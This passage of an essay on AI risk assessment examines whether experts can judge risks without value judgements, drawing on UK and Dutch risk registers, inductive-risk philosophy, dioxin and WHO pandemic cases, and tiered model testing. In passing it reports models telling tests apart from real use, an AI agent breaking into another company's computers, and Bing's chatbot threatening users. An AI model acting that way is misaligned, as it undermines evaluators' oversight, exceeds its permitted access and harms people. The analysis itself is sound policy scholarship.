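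The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, which sounds closer to taking the highest score than to taking an average. For example, one risk might score 5 for human welfare and 0 on the other six dimensions, while another scores 3 on all seven. An equally weighted average ranks the second risk higher, by 3 to about 0.7, but taking the highest score ranks the first higher, by 5 to 3. The rule for combining scores can therefore reverse a ranking, just as changing the weights did for risks X and Y.

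A recent change in the register fits the second rule better. Officials rated the impact of a water infrastructure failure as minor in 2025 and catastrophic in 2026. The UK government attributes the increase to new analysis of the effects on essential services. A change in one of the seven dimensions could raise an equally weighted average by at most 0.7 points, so either the highest scores largely determine the overall rating or other dimensions rose too.

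The 2025 edition also gives enough of the scale to calculate implied exchange rates.

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied price of a death at the bottom of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

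These prices assume that human welfare and the economy carry equal weight, and would be higher if welfare were given more. As disasters get larger, the price of a death rises on the British scale and falls on the AI survey's scale. The British increase could easily be a side effect of round numbers, since the money rises tenfold at each level and the deaths only about fivefold, though there may be a good reason to value deaths in a large disaster more highly.

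The two scales also use "catastrophic" for very different events. The British category starts at just over 1,000 deaths, a thousandth of the survey's threshold. The government places a future pandemic in that category, with a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. Taken literally, the survey would put all 24 AI risks in the same likelihood band, but for a catastrophe that would have to be far larger if measured in deaths. Officials and AI specialists evidently either disagree or are scoring different things.

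The register can't resolve this because AI has no separate position on its chart. The UK government classifies AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that wears down the economy, security or way of life, and argues that ordinary estimates of probability and impact suit such risks poorly. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks using a separate method. In the register's 2026 edition, officials responsible for acute risks must show how AI makes them worse, for example by speeding up cyberattacks. A sudden AI disaster fits poorly into this division between acute and chronic risks. When an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, the minister replied that a separate AI risk register at the technology department already did (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

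One of the weights in the British register is public: its scores focus mainly on effects within the United Kingdom, even when the event happens abroad. That is a normal choice for a national government, but it would make the register a poor guide to AI risks that fall mostly on other countries.

### The Dutch approach to AI

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research institutes and intelligence services in the Netherlands, produced the country's national risk analysis, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The Dutch government still treats the analysis, together with the 2023–2029 security strategy built on it, as the framework for policy. The analysts organise their work around what RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, describes as six national security interests: territorial, physical, economic and ecological security, social and political stability,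 and the international legal order. The network's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) sets out the impact criteria for scoring them.

When criteria are grouped under interests, it is easy to miss that "equal weights" can mean equal weight for each criterion or for each interest. If one interest has three criteria and another has one, weighting the criteria equally gives the first interest three times the weight of the second. Weighting the interests equally makes each of the three criteria count a third as much as the single one.

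Dutch analysts examined AI through the same six interests in *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024). They concluded that AI very likely strengthens existing threats to national security, which resembles the British view that AI makes other risks worse. They discuss discriminatory decisions by AI under the interest of social and political stability. This is reasonable in a security analysis, but it could make discrimination look less serious when the victims are few and unlikely to protest.

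### What quantitative risk modelling leaves to the user

Quantitative risk modelling estimates expected harm as a number instead of assigning a broad level such as "severe". Modellers break a scenario into steps, estimate each step from data or expert judgement, and combine the estimates. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt four large cyberattacks a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed and that each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $100 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises by $60 million to $160 million a year.

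Each of those numbers is a factual estimate that someone could check or dispute separately. This is an advantage over a single severity rating, which mixes an expert's beliefs about criminals with their views about what matters. The modellers still made some value judgements, such as counting financial losses but not the distress of people whose medical records leak.

A user makes a larger judgement when comparing two models. Suppose a second model finds that AI adds a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. Whether this is worse than losing $60 million to cyberattacks depends on the dollar value placed on a death. At the survey's threshold rate of $100,000, the ten deaths count as $1 million and the cyberattacks look 60 times worse. At the US Department of Transportation's $13 million, the deaths count as $130 million and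 the epidemic looks more than twice as bad. The ranking changes at $6 million a death, and neither model includes a value for a death.

A user also has to choose how to treat uncertainty. If the estimate of ten deaths is the average of a range from almost none to 200, a minister who plans for the average could set different priorities than one who plans for the upper end, even if both use the same model.

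## The case that experts cannot assess risk without value judgements

Choosing a scope or a severity scale involves values. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept this and still hold that the underlying factual findings, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, should depend on evidence alone. Supporters of the argument from inductive risk reply that experts need nonepistemic values even to decide whether a danger exists.

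### Rudner's argument about the standard of proof

The best-known early version comes from a philosopher, Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Earlier critics of value-free science had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study. Rudner found this unconvincing, because defenders can reply that the choice comes before the science begins. The 1953 argument instead concerns the moment when a scientist accepts a claim:

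1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with complete certainty.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be requires ethical values.

A scientist should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not insisted on being surer.

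Researchers often don't notice this choice because they follow a convention. Many use a 5% significance level, which means that when there is no real effect, they will wrongly report one about once in 20 tests. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the objection that scientists could report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had already answered that stating a probability means accepting the claim that it is the right one, and that claim could also be wrong. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with some criticisms of Rudner but still concludes that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

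### How the costs of error set a threshold

Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from comparing the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965, as Heather Douglas recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), and listed four outcomes of accepting or rejecting a claim. For a warning about a danger, they are:

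| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | Correct warning | False alarm, cost F |
| Stay silent | Missed danger, cost M | Correct silence |

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. An assessor who raises the alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. An assessor who stays silent is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × M. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when

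p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Conversely, anyone who wants to be 80% sure before giving a warning is treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed danger, whether or not they realize it.

The table simplifies by assigning zero harm to both correct outcomes. Magnus (2021) points out in *The scope of inductive risk* that the benefits of being right matter as well as the harms of being wrong. To include those benefits, we can redefine M as the harm that a warning would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm and an attack does 100. If a warning would prevent all the harm from the attack, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. If it would prevent only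 40% of that harm, the threshold rises to 10/50, or 20%. Experts can study how much a warning would help, but they still need value judgements to compare the harm of an attack with that of a false alarm.

### Two reports from the same weapons test

Testing can almost never rule anything out. When Bengio and colleagues write that tests in 2025 "could not rule out" that new models would help novices make biological weapons, this means in practice that the probability stayed above some threshold, which readers can't work out from the phrase. A company that put the chance at 2% and one that put it at 40% could use the same words.

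Suppose two assessors study the same results and agree that there is a 15% chance that a model would significantly help novices. The first worries most about mass deaths and considers a missed danger nine times as bad as needlessly restricting biology research. This assessor's threshold is 10%, so they report that they could not rule the danger out. The second places more value on the research, which could lead to new medicines, and considers a missed danger only three times as bad. This assessor's threshold is 25%, so they report no convincing evidence of danger. Both reports are honest, and they differ because the assessors' values differ. New evidence could make the reports agree, but only by pushing the probability below 10% or above 25%.

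Such evidence is hard to get. Bengio and colleagues report that thorough studies of how AI affects weapons development are rare, expensive and constrained by law and ethics. Most tests also cover only one tool at a time, but an attacker might combine several, so it is unclear whether the tests understate or overstate the risk.

The threshold also depends on what action the alarm triggers. Suppose that missing the danger would be a loss of 90, needless safeguards a loss of 10, and needlessly cancelling the release a loss of 60. If either step would prevent the harm, the thresholds are 10% for safeguards and 40% for cancellation, so a 15% chance justifies safeguards but not cancellation. A company can set its standard of proof for the decision it faces, but an international panel has a harder task because governments will use the same sentence for many different decisions.

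### Choices made before any conclusion

Rudner's argument covers only the final step of accepting a claim. Douglas argues that scientists risk errors with social consequences throughout their research, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. She takes her examples from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants.

In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts, and in 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they classified the slides by majority vote. Dioxin looks safer if pathologists treat borderline growths as harmless than if they treat them as cancerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after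 the 1990 count. Douglas notes that hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because at the two higher doses the pathologists could see the liver damage under the microscope.

Scientists also had to choose a model for low doses. Some assumed that dioxin does not cause cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The rat study couldn't settle this because it had only 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

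AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide whether a chatbot's partly correct laboratory instructions count as dangerous, or how to extrapolate from a test to a real attack. However, Douglas applies the argument only where scientists can foresee the consequences of a mistake, and AI evaluators often can't. The pathologists could, because regulators relied heavily on the rat study to set limits.

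Early choices are also hard to delegate. Matthew Brown, in *For Values in Science*, argues that they are too numerous and complex for scientists to leave them all to policymakers. Scientists may not know they are making these choices. Magnus gives the example of a technician who follows standard procedures without understanding the trade-offs that other people built into them. An AI evaluator who uses a ready-made benchmark may be in the same position.

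Assessors must also decide what counts as evidence. Medical policy often favours randomised trials, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopts a broader definition of evidence because the science of AI evaluation is immature. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence for risks that may arise from future AI systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An assessor who accepted only trials or documented damage would have almost nothing to report about these risks.

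### The WHO's pandemic definition

The choice of definition can settle whether something counts as a danger before anyone weighs the evidence. Monte Cairns's *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem* examines how the World Health Organization (WHO) changed its description of an influenza pandemic during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. In 2003, the WHO had described a pandemic as a new virus, against which people have no immunity, causing simultaneous epidemics with "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May 2009, it dropped the part about epidemics, deaths and illnesses. In June, it declared swine flu a pandemic. The virus turned out to be mild overall, so it fitted the new description but not the old one.

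The Council of Europe objected in 2010 that the WHO could now declare a pandemic without showing that it was likely to be severe. The WHO replied that it had changed a description of pandemics and had never offered a definition. Cairns doubts that this distinction matters much, because governments had based their response plans on the earlier understanding of the word.

The WHO faced the same trade-off as in the formula. Nobody knew at first how deadly the virus was. Missing a deadly pandemic could have led to a great many deaths, while a false alarm would mainly have cost money. This may well have justified an early declaration, but it's unclear whose values decided it. The decision was up to the WHO's Director-General, whom 15 experts advised in private. The assembly of member states met that May and discussed sharing viruses and vaccines, but not what "pandemic" should mean.

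Cairns argues that changing a definition differs from inductive risk, because no amount of data on swine flu could have shown which wording was correct. Cairns calls the danger of choosing a harmful definition "ontic risk" and explains the difference by comparison with a jury. Jurors may consider how bad it would be to convict an innocent person when they decide how much evidence they need, but they may not rewrite the law to make a defendant guilty. Changing a definition in the middle of a crisis is more troubling than lowering the standard of proof because it can make the assessor's claim true, whereas a claim accepted on less evidence can still turn out to be wrong.

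Definitions of AI risks leave similar room for value judgements. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That excludes an AI agent that broke into another company's computers before its operators shut it down, although a definition covering any agent acting outside its operators' control, however briefly, would include it. The wording matters less than it did in 2009, because a pandemic declaration was a signal for governments to start their response plans and an AI panel's choice of label generally has no such effect.

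### Limits on the role of values

*Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (Douglas, 2009) limits how scientists may use values. Values play an indirect role when they help decide how much evidence is enough, and a direct role when they serve as reasons for a conclusion. Douglas allows only the indirect role when scientists judge whether a claim is true. An assessor may therefore ask for less proof of a danger because missing it would be terrible, but may not report a danger because they want stricter laws.

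Douglas also argues that people in general have a moral duty to consider the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, and she sees no good reason to exempt scientists. The reviewer of *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this plausible but underdeveloped. He also objects that better evidence reduces uncertainty and therefore the need for values, so the same reasoning could support an ideal of keeping nonepistemic values to a minimum. That seems right, but it makes little practical difference for the most uncertain AI risks, where even the minimum role for values is large.

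Douglas accepts that values hardly matter when scientists are almost certain, or when their errors would affect nobody outside the field. The claim that experts cannot assess risk without value judgements is therefore too strong as a general rule. An evaluator who counts how many of 500 test questions a model answered correctly needs almost no value judgements. The claim is much more convincing for the conclusions that ministers care about, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release.

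### The evidence dilemma and the two costs

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that governments face because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. In the formula, F is the harm from acting on a danger that isn't real, and M is the harm from failing to act on one that is. Much of the argument about evidence-based AI policy is about which of these harms is larger.

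On one side, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They called for research on AI's marginal risk (the danger it adds to that of existing technology), a plan for which policies would suit which conditions, and testing, monitoring and incident reporting. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that by 2025 Bommasani's group was also stressing the need to produce evidence faster. A high standard makes sense where F is large, as with a ban on a type of model, which could stop a good deal of useful research.

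Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard for evidence can stop it from appearing at all. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

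Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a fair warning about motives, but the comparison is limited because researchers had already linked smoking to cancer by the mid-1960s, whereas for some AI risks the studies don't yet exist. They also report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Such ties might explain why someone worries more about false alarms, but they don't show that the worry is mistaken.

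Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate rules about what developers may do with AI, which they call substantive regulation, from rules about how developers do it, which they call process regulation. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and Britain one.

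The formula partly supports this distinction. If registration requires only some paperwork from companies, F is small and even a slight chance of danger could justify it. But registration does not prevent a catastrophe by itself, so M is only the harm that governments would avoid by having the information. That harm could be very small if nobody acts on the information.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence only before highly committal policies. Both groups favour more testing and reporting, and they differ mainly over whether the law should require it now. Bommasani and Casper both later joined the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report.

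A more basic objection is that nobody knows p. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) because there are no past data to check the estimates against. If they're right, nobody can put a reliable number into the formula. But governments still have to act or wait, and one that waits behaves as if p were below its threshold.

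### Proportionate testing

Governments can also seek better evidence before they decide. In the European Union, the law limits how much testing they can demand, because measures must be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, apply this standard to the tests that the AI Act requires for the most advanced general-purpose models. A test is suitable if it is informative enough about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome test would be as informative, and balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh what regulators learn.

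They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. To find out whether a model could exploit unknown flaws in software, a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the vulnerable code. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, but if it succeeds, the regulator may need to run a more realistic and expensive test, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

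Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 95 of the dangerous models and 360 of the 900 harmless ones solve a cheap initial test. Only five of the 545 models that fail the test are dangerous, or 0.9%, compared with 95 of the 455 that solve it, or 21%. A regulator who considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm should keep testing models only if their probability of being dangerous is above 10%, and so can stop testing those that failed, whereas a regulator who considers it 199 times as bad has a threshold of 0.5% and would keep testing them.

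Tiered testing therefore leaves fewer cases in which values decide the outcome, but someone still has to choose when to stop testing. Mougan and colleagues would continue until regulators have "adequate confidence" in the risk estimate, and they accept that weighing a test's burden against its value requires a normative judgement.

Their method also depends on failure on the cheap test being informative, which is becoming less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. If 50 of the 100 dangerous models failed the cheap test instead of five, 8.5% of the models that failed would be dangerous. The regulator with the 10% threshold would still stop after that test and miss half of the dangerous models.

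## The case for reporting evidence and leaving the weighing to governments

In the weapons test example, two assessors agreed there was a 15% chance of danger but published opposite conclusions. Defenders of the value-free ideal propose publishing the 15% and letting a government decide whether it is too high. Experts would report what is likely and how sure they are, and people who answer to voters would decide which harms matter most and how much risk to accept.

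### The democratic argument

The main reason for this division of labour is that experts lack the authority to trade one harm against another. MacGillivray, in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019), asks what entitles scientists to judge which social consequences are better than others. Nobody elected them, they aren't a representative sample of society, and training in toxicology or machine learning doesn't make anyone good at moral reasoning. An expert who demands more proof of a threat to privacy than of a threat to life has made a political decision, and voters can't remove them for it.

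The philosopher Gregor Betz extends the argument to individuals, who rely on science to run their lives and lose some freedom if the findings contain moral assumptions. Dressel, in *Inductive risk* (2022), argues more precisely that scientists restrict other people's choices illegitimately when they use their own values to rule out options that those people might want and have not agreed to give up. By this test, the Manhattan Project scientists did nothing wrong in treating an uncontrollable chain reaction as terrible, because nobody wanted one. AI-assisted surveillance is different, since people disagree about whether the gain in security justifies the loss of privacy.

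Defenders of the ideal also worry about wishful thinking. Dressel points out that Douglas's rule, which lets values set only the standard of proof, doesn't fully prevent it, because the evidence stops mattering if the stakes are lopsided enough. For example, an assessor who considers a missed catastrophe a million times as bad as a false alarm should raise the alarm whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about one in a million. No existing test of an AI model could show that the probability is that low, so this assessor would publish the same warning whatever the test results.

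Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, agree that experts should not impose their personal values, but argue that this doesn't show experts can do without values. Scientists could instead use the public's values, such as those of elected officials or those in an agency's legal mandate to protect health. This is a good answer for a national agency but a weaker one for an international panel, whose readers include governments that disagree about the relative importance of privacy, security and economic growth. The case for neutral reporting is stronger for such a panel because it has no single public whose values it could adopt.

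### The National Research Council's reports of 1983 and 1996

The best-known attempt to build this division into government comes from American regulation of toxic chemicals. After bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked for advice on whether to separate the people who assess risks from the people who regulate them. A National Research Council committee of 14 responded with a report in 1983. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* defined risk assessment as using the available facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects health, and risk management as weighing the policy options and choosing one in light of social, economic and political concerns.

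The committee recommended "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two but advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. Assessors and regulators need to talk to each other, and a separate body would respond more slowly to the agencies' needs. The committee also thought the basic problem was a lack of data, which a reorganisation would not fix.

This only partly separated facts from values. The National Research Council accepted that assessors may make policy choices where evidence is lacking, such as when choosing a mathematical model for the effects of low doses. The committee wanted government agencies to settle such choices in advance through uniform guidelines, with some flexibility for unusual scientific evidence, and to explain them in each written assessment. A later committee explained why in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). If individual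 assessors made these choices case by case, or managers influenced them, someone who wanted to regulate a particular substance, or to leave it alone, could bias the result.

Guidelines of this kind would suit AI testing. Evaluators could agree on how to count partly correct laboratory instructions before they know which company's model will benefit. Whoever writes the rule still has to make a value judgement. MacGillivray accepts this and argues that institutions are better placed than individual analysts to make that judgement, since they have more time, expertise and authority.

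The Council revised its approach in 1996, when a new committee wrote in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* that describing a risk involves "complex, value-laden judgments". The committee called for repeated rounds of analysis and discussion between experts and affected citizens, who may lack technical training but know things that the experts don't. It warned that an assessment built around one group's view of a problem will be inadequate for people who see it differently. It also cited a 1994 review of the clean-up of nuclear weapons sites, which had recommended involving the public even in defining the scope of the risk assessment.

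According to the National Academies, the 1996 committee conceded that people had legitimate concerns about whether its approach was practical. Douglas noted that the committee also did not discuss how much evidence is enough, so the problem of inductive risk remained. Hicks and colleagues think public deliberation could address that question too, and they cite a case in which Douglas believes it did. MacGillivray is more doubtful, because in practice such exercises mostly deal with which questions to ask and which consequences matter. Even that would be a large improvement for AI. Citizens don't need to understand model evaluations to say whether a severity scale should put election interference on the same level as a loss of $10,000.

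### Reporting probabilities

In 1956, Jeffrey argued that scientists should report only probabilities. One of his examples was the question of whether a stock of polio vaccine is free of active virus. How sure anyone needs to be depends on how the vaccine will be used. A batch for children requires more certainty than a batch for laboratory animals, and the scientist who tests it may not know which it is for. If the scientist reports a probability, each user can apply their own standard. An international AI panel is in much the same position, because its readers are considering many different policies.

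Hicks and colleagues build on Rudner's answer that a stated probability could also be wrong. They argue that anyone who reports a figure has already decided how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise to be, and that bad choices may harm people.

MacGillivray replies that an assessor who is uncertain about a probability can average the possible values, weighting each by how likely it is. Suppose an assessor thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The combined estimate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%. The assessor can then say separately how much they expect new data to change it. A minister would learn that the best estimate is 15% and that one good study could change it substantially. The IPCC already reports confidence in its findings as well as likelihood.

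This deals with the worry that every probability needs another probability behind it, but it doesn't fully answer Hicks and colleagues, because somebody still chose 5% and 25% as the candidates and stopped looking for others. Even so, Jeffrey's proposal would be much better than a phrase such as "could not rule out", which gives ministers no probability to compare with their own standard.

Katie Steele objects that after advisers form their estimates, they must convert them into coarse official scales, and that this conversion requires value judgements. The British risk register, for example, has a likelihood band of 5–25% over five years. An adviser whose estimate runs from 3% to 8% has to choose a side of the 5% line, and it would be odd to do so without considering whether overstating the risk would be worse than understating it. Printing the original range next to the band would solve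 the problem for careful readers, but many ministers will see only the band.

### Hedging claims until they are safe

Betz defended this position in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. Nobody has to weigh the consequences of error before stating that coal burns, because the chance of error is negligible. Scientists can make an uncertain claim almost as safe to state by adding conditions or widening a range. For example, an evaluator may be unsure whether a model would help novices make weapons but almost certain that the probability is between 2% and 40%.

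However, claims that are unlikely to be wrong are often uninformative. Suppose one government would act on any probability above 10% and another only above 25%. A range of 2–40% helps neither decide. Given a range of 12–18%, the first would act and the second would not, but this narrower range is more likely to be wrong. Someone has to decide how much risk of error to accept for a more useful answer. Hicks and colleagues consider this tension the core of the argument from inductive risk.

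Dressel seems right that scientists can sometimes hedge enough to avoid the problem, but that in many cases they would have to give up meaningful results to do so. Hedging works well for a claim such as "the model solved 380 of these 500 tasks under these conditions", but badly for forecasts of catastrophe, where an honest range may run from almost no risk to a level that would justify emergency measures.

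### Putting the values in a decision analysis

MacGillivray applies the value-free ideal only to weighing evidence, estimating quantities and choosing models. He writes that it would be "ludicrous" to claim that the whole of risk analysis could be free of values, because people need them to decide which risks to prioritise, how to frame them and how to value the consequences. Even if he is right, this would not make an AI panel's choice of scope neutral.

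His main complaint is that philosophers rely on an outdated picture of regulation, in which a substance is either safe or unsafe and the government bans it or doesn't. American law once took this approach to food additives that cause cancer. It became unworkable as chemists found more and more carcinogens in food, some much stronger than others. Regulators now mostly want to know how large a risk is and what each possible measure would achieve.

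Overestimating a flood risk would have different consequences depending on whether officials resettle people, build levees or improve evacuation plans. An analyst who adjusted the estimate to reflect those consequences would need a separate version for every policy, which MacGillivray considers unmanageable. He proposes instead that assessors produce one neutral estimate, with its uncertainties, and that society's values enter openly through a formal decision analysis.

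Suppose experts estimate a 15% chance that a new AI model will enable an attack, and expect safeguards to prevent 80% of the harm. Ministers value the harm from an attack at 100 units, the research lost to safeguards at 10 and the benefits lost by cancelling the model at 40.

| Option | Cost of the measure | Expected harm from an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 15 |
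| Release with safeguards | 10 | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | 13 |
| Cancel the release | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Safeguards are the best choice here. Ministers who valued the lost research at 14 units instead of 10 would get a total of 17 for safeguards and should release the model without them. They could decide this without asking the experts to change anything, and voters could see exactly why the two groups of ministers disagreed.

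With the original values, safeguards are worth having if the probability of an attack is above 12.5%. If the experts' range is 13–18%, their uncertainty does not affect the decision. If it is 8–18%, the decision depends on where in that range the true probability lies. MacGillivray recommends using several models and varying the assumptions to find out how wide the range should be. Hicks and colleagues reply that analysts still have to decide which models to include, how many to run and which data to trust, and that they cannot make all of these choices by a formal method. An analyst who drops one pessimistic model may narrow the range enough to determine whether safeguards are adopted.

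Hicks and colleagues also reject the idea that inductive risk is too complicated for scientists to consider. Researchers sometimes find it hard to obtain informed consent from the people they study, but nobody concludes that consent doesn't matter. Universities and governments have set up training, guidelines and ethics boards to help. Hicks and colleagues accept that philosophers have often used too simple a model of policy, and that much work remains on how scientists should handle inductive risk in practice.

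MacGillivray's approach is most convincing when the disputed choices are few enough to show to a minister. In the dioxin case, scientists could have presented the results with and without assuming that a safe dose exists. Governments would have faced a very wide range of possible limits, but they would have known they were making a choice. This would have been more democratic than leaving scientists to pick one model, even though scientists would still have decided which two models to present.

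Many AI risks are harder to present like this. MacGillivray himself calls it an act of faith to calculate a single best policy when the models leave out important processes and the data barely constrain them. He suggests instead policies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures, or measures that governments can introduce in stages and revise. These methods don't require precise probabilities, but someone still has to choose which futures are plausible enough to include, and much of the expert disagreement about loss of control is over that question.

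### How much of the ideal survives

Dressel tests the ideal on an imaginary perfect scientist, who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. This scientist gives scientific benefits a weight of T and other benefits a weight of 1 − T, so each option is worth

T × scientific benefit + (1 − T) × other benefit.

A fully value-free scientist sets T at 1. Dressel finds nothing incoherent about this, so the argument from inductive risk does not show that value-free science is impossible in principle.

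Always setting T at 1 can give up public benefit for no scientific gain, which Dressel argues would be wrong. Suppose two tests of an AI model would each bring 60 units of scientific benefit, but one would bring 30 units of public benefit and the other 50. With T at 1, the scientist is indifferent between them and might as well roll a die, an option Betz mentions. With T at 0.9, the scientist would choose the second test, which scores 59 to the first test's 57.

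If the first test were scientifically better, with 70 units against 60, the second would win only if T fell below about 0.67. Dressel thinks the perfect scientist should then choose the first. For real scientists, he allows exceptions when the public benefit is much larger than the scientific loss. In those cases, he thinks national academies or research associations should set the weight through written guidelines, and the scientists should present the decision as an ethical one.

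Dressel's argument therefore preserves much of the ideal, but less for AI than for an established science. He expects near-ties to be common in young fields, where nobody knows which approach will prove more fruitful and scientists can estimate probabilities only as ranges. AI evaluation fits this description well.

Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend the ideal more strongly in *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They accept that any scientific conclusion might be wrong, but deny that scientists therefore need social values to decide when the evidence is sufficient. In their view, critics misunderstand statistical thresholds. A 5% significance level helps researchers decide whether an experiment detected a real difference. Before accepting a broader claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, scientists want to see different methods agree and alternative explanations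 fail.

Uygun-Tunc and Tunc add that social values would make disagreements harder to resolve. Scientists who disagree about evidence share the aim of finding the truth, so further research tends to bring them together, but there is no comparable way to settle a disagreement about how to weigh lives against liberty. They conclude that using social values to set standards of evidence would usually make scientific conclusions less justified.

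This is a good defence of science that can wait. But Uygun-Tunc and Tunc acknowledge that a more limited form of the inductive risk argument may still be a problem for policy advice, and possibly for hurried research. AI risk assessment is usually both. Checking a finding by several independent methods can take years, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

### Who sets acceptable risk levels for AI

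In some industries, regulators already set the acceptable level of risk and engineers estimate whether a product meets it. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

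These limits make it easy to separate the estimate of a risk from the decision about whether to accept it. If engineers put the risk from a nuclear plant at 1 in 50,000 a year, that estimate falls between the two limits. A critic can argue separately that the engineers underestimated the risk or that the limits are too generous.

Frontier AI companies mostly set their own risk levels and seldom express them as a probability of harm. The 2025 company frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed usually use capability thresholds instead. If a model crosses one of Meta's thresholds, the company may withhold it or stop developing it. Anthropic and OpenAI apply stricter safety and security standards when a model crosses a threshold.

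A capability threshold combines an estimate of risk with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a company reports that its model stayed below the threshold for helping novices make weapons. Outsiders can check whether the tests support this, but they can't tell what probability of an attack the company associates with the threshold, or what probability it would consider too high. The same company usually chooses the threshold, judges whether the model has reached it and decides whether to release the model.

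Some developers instead judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to a baseline they choose. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use several baselines, including human performance and their own previous models. The choice of baseline can hide a decision about acceptable risk. If every company accepts a small increase over its competitors' latest models, the total risk can keep rising without anyone deciding that the new level is acceptable.

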